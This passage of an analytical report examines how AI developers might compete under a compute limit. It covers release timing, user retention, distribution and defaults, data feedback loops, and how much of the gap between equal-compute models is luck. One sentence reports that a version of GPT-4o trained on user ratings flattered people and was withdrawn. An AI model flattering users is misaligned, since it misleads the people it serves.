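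AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait, with companies allowed to use a model for AI research only once it was nine months old. Customers would then probably get each new model before the developer's own researchers could use it, which reverses the usual order. A quick release would also become more valuable, because selling the model would be the main thing a developer could do with it during those nine months.

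Release can also happen gradually. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. When a release is staggered, the date the largest customers get access matters more than the announcement date.

### Whether early users stay

Evidence from other industries doesn't favour the first company to enter a market. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 categories of consumer products in 1993 and found that 47% of the companies that created a market later failed. The companies that went on to lead those markets entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. Earlier research had found much larger advantages for pioneers, partly because it relied on surveys of surviving companies, which often described themselves as pioneers.

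Other chatbots came before ChatGPT, but it was the first that very large numbers of people wanted to use, and it has kept much of its early lead. According to the web-traffic firm Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to about 65% a year later, while Gemini's rose from under 6% to over 21%. Google released its first chatbot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but gained little ground until its models had largely caught up.

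OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many were still active in later months. About 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Users who started later left much faster. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its release month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers.

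a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* explains this as a matter of fit. The first users of a new model include people with a problem that no earlier model could solve. If the model solves it, they build their work around it and have little reason to leave. People who arrive later are more often just trying it out, or already have what they need from another model.

Being early isn't enough, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal group, even among their first users. Some DeepSeek users left and came back two or three months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives. If the a16z explanation is right, two equally capable models released a month apart should do very differently, because the first would solve the new problems and the second would offer nothing new.

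The data can't establish that explanation. Early users may be keener than later ones, whatever model they try. Google had offered previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March, so its loyal June group weren't its earliest users. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch easily, and the figures leave out ChatGPT's own users and companies that buy directly from developers. Users are tracked separately for each model, so someone who moves to the same company's next model may count as having left.

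Businesses seem to stay with a supplier longer. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, only 11% of companies using language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from their existing supplier. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on such models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A supplier can lose share without losing customers when the market grows this fast. If total spending quadruples, a supplier whose revenue stays the same loses three-quarters of its share. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its market share estimates call for some caution.

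### How models reach users

The companies' own figures show how many people each of them can reach:

| Product | Reported users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 900 million a week | February 2026 |
| Gemini app | over 750 million a month | end of 2025 |
| Meta AI | about 1 billion a month | May 2025 |
| Microsoft's Copilot apps | over 100 million a month | mid-2025 |

Developers rank differently by revenue than by number of users. In spring 2026 OpenAI was making about $2 billion a month, or roughly $27 a year for each weekly user. Anthropic was already earning more, mostly from businesses and programmers, with a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

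#### Defaults and bundles

A default works because many people never change it. In the US antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only about 6% of searches overall. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the default, since people who strongly prefer Google are more likely to install another browser. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 for default placement on other companies' phones and browsers.

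Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested how defaults affect people's choice of search engine in a 2025 field experiment. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, Bing gained only about one percentage point of market share. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many people didn't bother to change it back. Defaults therefore seem to matter most when products are so similar that few people care about the difference, and a compute limit might create that situation.

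Being the default assistant on most devices can outweigh a small difference in quality but not a large one. Suppose 40% of people use whatever assistant comes with their device, and one of two equally good models is the default on three-quarters of devices. If everyone else splits evenly, that model gets 60% of users. If its rival improves enough to win 70% of the people who do choose, the default model's share falls to 48%.

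Default placement doesn't always make a product's users the model developer's customers. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for a new version of Siri. Google gets paid, but people will still be talking to Siri, on Apple's devices and servers.

Bundling, or including a product in something people already pay for, has let a later product overtake an early leader. Microsoft added its workplace chat program, Teams, to Office subscriptions in 2017. By July 2019, Teams had 13 million daily users and had passed Slack, which launched three years before Teams.

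Microsoft had much less success with AI. Its Copilot assistants ran mainly on OpenAI's models and appeared in Windows, Edge and Office, so comparing them with ChatGPT comes close to testing the effect of distribution when model quality is equal. In mid-2025 the Copilot assistants had just over 100 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. By January 2026 Microsoft had sold 15 million seats for the paid Office version, about 3% of its business subscribers. That version costs extra, so it's not a true bundle, and people may have preferred ChatGPT's design. Still, even with a near-equal model and a place on most of the world's office computers, Copilot did not overcome ChatGPT's name recognition.

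Meta got its assistant to a billion monthly users by putting it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, but this neither produced a leading model nor brought in much revenue.

#### Business contracts and price

A large company usually has to check a supplier's security, negotiate terms and connect the model to its own systems before its staff can use it. After that, it gains little by switching to an equally good rival. Cloud providers shorten the process, since a company that already buys from Amazon can buy Claude through the same contract. By late 2025 Anthropic sold its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which let it reach many businesses without a sales force as large as theirs.

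Price matters more to customers who can switch easily. The investor Tunguz notes in *The AI Colander* that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on a combined benchmark in July 2026, but GPT-5.5 was 28% cheaper to run. He describes startups that build on whichever model is best one month and move to another the next. On OpenRouter, by contrast, models that cost 10% less had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That comparison mixes strong models with weak ones, so it is little evidence of how customers would choose between two equally good models. Price should matter far more in that choice, which favours a developer that trained a smaller model on more text and can run it cheaply.

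#### Enough chips to serve demand

A developer can't take on new customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because of demand for Astra. Customers it turned away could go to a competitor.

Serving capacity runs out quickly, as a rough calculation shows. The 500-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs about 10¹² operations per token. If a chip serves users at 10% of its peak speed, a lower share than in training, it produces 100 tokens a second, and 100,000 chips produce about 860 billion a day. That is enough for 86 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day, or 86,000 programmers whose agents each use 10 million. The developer with the most chips therefore keeps an advantage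 in serving agents, even if a limit on training compute makes its model no better than anyone else's.

A policy requiring more external use could make this advantage less important. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Supply would rise, and if the companies' models were equally good, much of the benefit would probably go to customers through lower prices.

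### From users to data to better models

Distribution could create a lasting advantage in model quality if a developer with more users got better training data, made a better model and attracted still more users. There is good evidence for parts of this loop, but little evidence that it decides races between frontier developers.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained in 2022, is the best early example of how valuable it is to know what people ask a model. OpenAI collected prompts that people had sent to its earlier models and paid contractors to write and rank answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. But OpenAI used only tens of thousands of prompts, and any company with a modest product can collect that many.

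More data of the same kind soon adds little. If a developer wants to know which of two answer styles people prefer, a million ratings give a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. Ten million reduce it to about 0.03, which makes no practical difference. A larger user base helps more with rare tasks. If one conversation in ten million involves a particular kind of engineering problem, a developer with a billion conversations has about 100 examples, while a developer with ten million has about one.

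Feedback works best when users' actions show whether the model succeeded. The code editor Cursor trained its suggestion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In September 2025 it reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Some of that gain may come from making only the suggestions programmers were most likely to accept. Completing a line of code is also much simpler than the work frontier models do.

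Ratings from ordinary users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

The record is longer for search engines, where Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data on searches and clicks would improve its results only slightly. In AI, the company with by far the most users since 2022 lost its lead to one with far fewer, which is evidence against a strong general feedback loop. A narrower loop may still exist in programming. Anthropic's models received more than 60% of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of 2025, and feedback from programmers is unusually informative. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't train on business customers' data by default, so much of the most useful data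 isn't used for training. AI Futures Project would forbid all training on customer data, to stop companies from doing their research through outside use.

The feedback loop through revenue is probably stronger. At $2 per chip-hour, each extra $1 billion of annual revenue is enough to rent about 57,000 chips for a year. A developer already training at the compute limit can use those chips for running experiments, generating synthetic data and serving more customers.

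### Why equal models may share the market

Because customers want different things, a developer with a slightly better model gets a somewhat larger share of the market, not all of it as in the auction model. Suppose people's tastes range evenly from those who would choose model A unless B were 10 points better on some quality scale to those who would choose B unless A were 10 points better. If the models are equally good, each gets half the market. If A is 2 points better, it gets 60%.

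OpenRouter looks like a market of this kind. In late 2025, programming and other technical work made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models there. Role-play and casual conversation made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models, while people used Google's for a wider mix that included translation, science and law. Price and content rules explain some of this split, so it might not persist if the models were equal in every respect.

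Limited capacity also divides the market. If the most popular developer has chips for only half the demand, the other half goes to someone else. Businesses often want a second supplier in case the first has an outage or raises its prices. A chatbot also doesn't become much more useful when a user's friends use the same one, unlike a social network, where that effect can drive out competitors. Shared workspaces and assistants that remember years of conversations could later concentrate the market more.

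Developers whose models tie in quality share the market, though rarely equally, and distribution determines their shares. Distribution also makes a narrow lead in quality worth less, so developers have less reason to rush a release by a week or two.

Other prizes don't depend on distribution. Benchmarks rank models regardless of how many people use them, and a company could automate its own research before it had sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by late 2025 without releasing a product. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 170,000 chips for a year, enough for many training runs at the compute limit but a tenth as many as OpenAI had at the time.

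## How much of the difference at equal compute is luck

Two models trained with the same compute can differ because one developer is better at its work or because one run happened to turn out well. A better data filter is a lasting advantage because it helps every model a developer trains until rivals copy it. Luck comes in when a design that did well in small tests does worse than expected at full size, or when a model learns more than anyone expected from a new set of training tasks. This luck doesn't carry over from one run to the next, and it is the only part of the difference that behaves like the coin in the auction model.

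A researcher can't tell from one pair of models whether the difference in their scores comes from luck or from a lasting advantage, but can tell from a series of models from each developer. The researcher predicts each model's score from its compute and release date, then measures how far the actual score is above or below the prediction. A developer whose last model beat its predicted score will usually do so again if the differences come from lasting advantages, but its last result won't help predict its next one if they come from luck.

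If one developer wins 70% of its comparisons with a rival, researchers need about 37 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing that record from luck at the usual 5% significance level. With a new pair of models every two months, that would take about six years, so researchers pool comparisons from many developers.

### What 809 models show

The largest study of this kind comes from three MIT researchers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

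ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. The left side converts the score to log-odds, which keep rising steadily with compute where the score would flatten out near 100%. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score 69%. All models released at about the same time share a period effect, and all models from one developer share a developer effect. The model effect is the part of the log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

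Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. By this measure, progress shared by the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period and the last. Nvidia, the most efficient developer, used compute 61 times as efficiently as the small developers in the baseline group. The gaps between models from the same developer are almost as large. Among ten major developers, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

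Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in log-odds, release period for about 3% and the developer for about 18%. The other 47% is specific to the individual model. The developer therefore accounts for about 27% of the roughly 65% that compute and release period leave unexplained, and this share is also 27% for the 122 models from major developers. If this share measures lasting advantage correctly, a developer whose model performed as if it had ten times its actual compute should expect its next model to perform as if it had only 1.9 times its actual compute (10^0.27).

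Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the share of unexplained variation attributed to the developer rises to between 40% and 50%. This is weaker evidence that skill decides a frontier race than it appears, because the sample is small for the number of developers in it. Even if developers made no difference, fitting a separate effect for each would account for about 16% of the unexplained variation by chance.

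#### Why the leftover isn't all luck

The 47% is an upper limit on luck, and the true share is probably well below it. Some of the 47% is deliberate specialisation. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a maths benchmark, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, as one would expect if only some developers had aimed their models at maths. Some of it is lasting advantage that the equation attributes to individual models. The developer effect is fixed for the whole period, so if a company found a much better method in 2024 and kept using it, the gain would look like a series of lucky models. The equation also puts the smaller developers into three groups by size, so any lasting difference within a group becomes part of the model effect.

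Errors in the compute figures also end up in the model effect. Closed developers don't publish these figures, so the study uses outside estimates. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have needed more than three years for such a run, so the estimate is almost certainly far too high. This makes GPT-4.5 look like a very unlucky or badly made model. In the comparison between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, extra compute adds 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while the model effect subtracts 1.3. A 45-fold overestimate of compute would account for all of that loss. Leaving out every model with an outside estimate doesn't change the study's main conclusions, but it removes most of the developers that matter at the frontier.

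We should treat the 61-fold advantage with the same caution. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, one of the most efficient models in the data, was made by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the equation leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because it has no data on how much compute they use to answer. Adding the ten excluded models, including o1, hardly changed the shares, but ten models among 809 couldn't have changed them much. All frontier models are now reasoning models, and developers' methods have differed most in post-training, so the split between skill and luck could be quite different today.

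### From the spread to the odds

Suppose one developer has a lasting advantage worth a factor of g in compute. Each new model also gets its own luck, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, measured in powers of ten of compute. Then

chance that the better developer has the better model = Φ(log₁₀(g) / (√2 × s))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 is there because both developers' luck counts.

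If the whole 41-fold gap were luck, s would be 0.63, because log₁₀(41) is 1.61 and the middle 80% of a normal distribution spans 2.56 standard deviations. A model with one standard deviation of good luck would then match an average model trained with more than four times the compute. The table compares this spread with two smaller ones.

| Lasting advantage | s = 0.63 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
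| 1.05 times the compute | 51% | 53% | 77% |
| 1.2 times | 54% | 61% | over 99% |
| 2 times | 63% | 86% | over 99% |
| 3 times | 70% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 times | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

A threefold advantage is reasonable to consider because the developer effects of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI differ by at most a factor of about 3 in the regression on the 61 largest models. However, the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the gaps between the estimates.

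With more rivals, the better developer is more likely to lose through bad luck. A developer with a threefold advantage over each of three equal rivals has the best model 47% of the time if s is 0.63 and 89% of the time if s is 0.2. A longer race helps the better developer. One that wins 70% of single comparisons has an 84% chance of winning at least three out of five. Luck therefore matters much more when the prize depends on one model, such as the first that can automate AI research, than when it depends on many generations of models, as revenue does. Over many generations, the better developer is a clear favourite even at the widest spread.

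#### Six models with nearly equal compute

The spread of 0.63 comes from a mixed collection of models, many of them small. Epoch AI's data allow a narrower comparison of six reasoning models from the second half of 2025, which it estimates each used between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 144.8 |
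| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 141.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 143.9 |

The standard deviation of these scores is 2.4 points. We can convert points to compute using the scale on which Ho and colleagues built the index. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart on that scale, so with their value of k, one point corresponds to about a 1.3-fold increase in compute. The standard deviation across the six models is therefore 0.26 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 0.2 after subtracting the index's own margin of error.

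This estimate is rough because it covers only six models and the conversion depends on an uncertain k. But the 0.2 includes real differences in skill and five months of general progress, so the part due to luck should be smaller. For developers with similar compute and a similar kind of model, the middle column of the table looks much more accurate than the first, though it may still overstate the role of chance.

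### Repeating the same run

The most direct way to measure luck is to train the same model again and change only the seed, the number the software uses to randomly generate the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text.

Overall scores vary little between runs in most of these experiments. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's new training method added between 1.7 and 1.9 points with each seed, several times the half-point difference due to luck. Half a point corresponds to about 6% more compute on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for a different benchmark. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages of 55.5 to 55.7 when only the last tenth of a run was repeated, on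 three different sets of text. Performance was also largely stable across seeds in *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pretraining runs. These results suggest a spread of about 0.02 or less, which is the last column of the table. With that spread, a developer with even a 5% advantage in efficiency wins most comparisons.

Scores on individual benchmarks vary more than averages do. In the *Metadata Conditioning* experiment, results on one of the ten tasks ranged from 63.1 to 64.8, and such differences largely cancelled out in the average. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy varied greatly on many benchmarks, even when the order of the text stayed the same. Fine-tuning can also be less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores by about twice the error from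 having just 1,000 test questions. The paper had been comparing recipes on the assumption that repeating one would give the same score.

All of these models are tiny by frontier standards, and it isn't obvious how the results carry over. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model. The Chinchilla formula implies that doubling the compute at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by about the same amount. If the variation in loss didn't shrink as runs grew, a lucky seed could lower a frontier model's loss as much as doubling the compute.

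Luck probably does matter less in large runs, because developers can predict their loss well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, which would have been impossible if large runs varied much at random. The accuracy of a forecast still depends on the method. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a project that estimated more than a thousand scaling laws from hundreds of existing models to work out which small models give reliable predictions. A developer that is good at forecasting can abandon bad designs before the full-size run, so part of what looks like luck in a weaker developer's results is poor forecasting.

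### When a flagship disappoints

The random seed is a small part of what can go wrong with a frontier model. A developer chooses the architecture, the data and the post-training tasks months in advance, and some of those choices turn out badly. Nobody repeats such a run to find out whether a bad result was luck, but the developer's next models give some indication.

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind the leading model on Epoch AI's index. Llama 4 Maverick, released the following April, was almost 12 points behind. If bad luck alone had caused this, Meta should have returned to about its old position with its next major release. Muse Spark, which came out a year after Llama 4, was six points behind the leader, and an updated version was seven behind in August 2026. So perhaps half of the Llama 4 shortfall was temporary and the rest reflected a lasting disadvantage, which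 fits with Meta's loss of so many of the original Llama researchers. The shortfall also reflects Meta's late start with reasoning models, since Maverick, unlike the leading models, wasn't one.

GPT-4.5 looks more like a single bad bet. Seven weeks after its release, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored almost exactly the same and cost customers a small fraction as much. By April 2025 the company was back in first place with o3. OpenAI could recover because it already had another line of research going well, while a developer with fewer chips might have had only one.

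### Turnover at the top

If luck decided which developer had the best model, the lead should move often between developers. The leading model does change often. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, but the 17 models that took the lead between then and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The lead changes companies much less often than it changes models. From January 2025 to August 2026, the index had 11 new leading models, but the lead passed to a different company only five times, and OpenAI held it on about 80% of days. OpenAI made eight of the 11 models, Google two and Anthropic one. If each new leader had been equally likely to come from any of the three, there would have been only about a 3% chance that one of them produced eight or more.

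OpenAI's record is weaker evidence of skill than this suggests. It released new models more often than its rivals, and some of the eight, such as o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were versions of a model that was already in the lead. OpenAI also had more chips than Anthropic. A compute limit would remove this possible reason for its long lead, so the lead could change hands more often than in these 20 months.

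Many of the changes were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount, and its estimates shift as it adds benchmarks. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but in the September data, Fable 5 led by 0.8. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. One of the five changes of developer therefore depends on which version of the data is used.

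The choice of measure matters as much. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on its own. By November both companies had new models, which *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes as the top models on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) again placed Anthropic's model first, though OpenAI's did better on tests of 3D design and robotics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work. Rankings based on users' votes can be even more fragile, and MIT News reports that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first.

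These disagreements look like luck to a developer that needs to top one particular list, but some of them recur. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on an image-understanding benchmark. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164 on software engineering, despite being behind overall. Kan and colleagues also call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. This advantage in programming has lasted several generations of models and is probably deliberate. At equal compute, OpenAI and Anthropic could each keep leading in different fields, and the overall ranking would depend on how the list weights those fields.

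### Whether level developers would gamble

Developers can also choose how much their results depend on luck. They can refine a proven recipe, or risk the permitted training run on a new architecture or an untried reinforcement learning method. A limit that equalized their compute would change which choice makes sense.

With two equal developers, each wins half the time, and a gamble that widens one developer's spread without changing its average quality doesn't alter those odds. A gamble that lowers its average quality reduces its chance of winning. With more developers and a single prize, a gamble can help, because coming last is no worse than coming second. If one of four equal developers doubles its spread from 0.2 to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.2, its chance of having the best model rises from 25% to 35%. Its chance would still be 25% if the gamble also lowered its models' average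 quality by as much as losing a quarter of its compute would. The other three have the same incentive to gamble, and if all four do, each again has a 25% chance.

A developer that is behind has a stronger reason to take risks. Against a rival with a threefold advantage, it wins 5% of comparisons when both have a spread of 0.2, and about 23% if it triples its own spread. The leader prefers a predictable outcome, and can sometimes get one by making the same bet as its rival, which preserves its lead whether or not the bet succeeds. In Luís Cabral's 2003 model of research races, the leader plays safe and the follower takes the risk under some conditions. So a limit that closed the gap between two developers would make the weaker one less inclined to gamble, but a limit that brought several to the same level could make all of them more inclined to gamble.

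The incentive to pursue risky research depends on how the rewards are divided. If customers split between two models according to the difference in quality, a gamble that leaves average quality the same also leaves expected sales the same, so a cautious company would avoid it. Risky research makes the most sense in a race to automate AI research first, where the second developer to succeed might get very little.

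A developer with enough chips to train several models at the limit doesn't depend on any one of them turning out well. Suppose one developer trains five models with different designs and releases the best, while an equally skilled rival can train only one. Each of the six models is equally likely to be the best, so the first developer wins five times out of six (83%), however much the results vary. At the price assumed earlier, the four extra runs would cost about $336 million. The designs would have to differ substantially, since five runs of one recipe share most of their luck, and the developer would need tests good enough to identify the best model.
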